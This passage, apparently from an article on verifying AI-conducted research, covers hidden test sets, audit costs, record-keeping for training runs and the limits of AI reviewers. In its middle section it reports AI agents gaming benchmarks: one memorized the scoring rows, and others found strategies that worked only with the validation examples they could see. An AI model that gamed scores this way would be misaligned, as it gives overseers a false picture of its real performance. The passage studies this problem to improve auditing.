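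In the example, the hidden test would give about 88.4% on average, whichever run the agent had picked and however many it had tried, so it is the best protection against undisclosed runs when the auditor cannot count them. A single result would still vary by about a point in either direction, occasionally by two. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh questions removed the average bias from reported gains but left individual estimates off by about 6 points.

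Hidden tests often change an experiment's conclusion. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports that three changes to small coding agents did best in an initial comparison. On new tasks, the changes shifted performance by −0.35, −0.39 and +4.10 points, and none passed the test for a real improvement.

The hidden set loses its value if the agent receives a score after every attempt and keeps adjusting. Detailed feedback is especially risky. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that heavily reused benchmarks often stay useful for longer than worst-case theory suggests. But agents that could see individual validation examples and were told to maximize the score aggressively found strategies that did not work without those examples. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), one of two leading agents memorized the rows that determined its score, while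 the other chose a more general method despite its lower score.

### Errors that pass every check

A correctly computed number can still measure the wrong thing. *Rollout Cards* (2026) gives an example from MLE-Bench, a set of machine learning competitions. The same stored submissions score 34.2% if success means beating the median competitor and 13.3% if it means winning a gold medal. An auditor who repeats either calculation will get the same score. The auditor can require the agent to register its definition of success in advance, but someone still has to judge whether that definition suits the question.

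Experiments that call another company's model are difficult to repeat because the answers vary between runs, and Vaccaro warns that a provider may change a model's behavior without changing its name. An archive of every question and answer lets the auditor repeat the later steps of the experiment, but it doesn't show that the answers came from the named model unless the provider signs them. If the provider has withdrawn the model, the auditor cannot get new answers for comparison.

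Some long training runs on many machines are asynchronous, meaning each machine sends its updates when they are ready. The order of arrival affects the weights, so the auditor needs a record of that order to repeat the run. In online reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training data as it goes, so the prover cannot commit to the data at the start. Shavit sees no obvious way to extend early commitments to this case. The prover can commit to each batch as it appears, but this gives a dishonest prover more chances to adjust the data. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* describes long campaigns spread across several agents and facilities as much harder to verify than a single result.

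Adding more AI auditors helps only if they make different mistakes. If two reviewers each miss one error in six, one error in 36 escapes both when their misses are unrelated, but one in six escapes when they miss the same errors. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found that agents' internal reviews mostly gave "Weak Reject" to papers that human experts rejected outright. The agents then made small revisions, although they needed to change direction. A few checks by people who know the field may therefore reveal more than many checks by similar models.

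### Who should pay for the checks?

The 2026 roadmap recommends that researchers treat the whole run as the unit to reproduce. The record of the run should include the plan, the agent's actions, the versions of the data and models, and any human approvals. The roadmap's first-year target is to build verification into every stage of an experiment. It also recommends that benchmarks report how much verification adds to the cost. It calls for large public programs to provide funding and computing power, and for companies to meet the same standards as public laboratories.

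Other proposals place more of the burden on whoever ran the experiment. Vaccaro argues that the original researchers should disclose their choices because only they know the full history, and reviewers lack the time and money to search for alternatives. Funding agencies would require registration and help pay for training in it. Under Shavit's system, the prover would pay to pause its chips and store its training logs. Governments could force companies to accept this, but Shavit expects much better cooperation if the checks add 1% to the cost of training rather than 20%.

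Keita and Homan want an independent nonprofit to run the signing service, with support from conferences, journals, universities, laboratories and governments. Conferences would make the records voluntary at first and could require them within about three to eight years. Reuel and colleagues take no position on which policies governments should adopt.

An audit has two costs, recording the run and repeating segments of it later, and different parties can pay them. Only the prover can record a run while it happens, which is inexpensive for small experiments, but anyone with suitable hardware can repeat the segments. If a conference received 10,000 reports like the 200-run example, the 1.5% check would take about 3,000 GPU-hours, which the conference could cover with a small submission fee. For a single training run that cost $100 million, checking the same percentage would cost $1.5 million.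 It is reasonable to charge the developer for this, but a regulator or another independent body should choose the auditor, because an auditor who depends on the developer for future work has a reason to be lenient.
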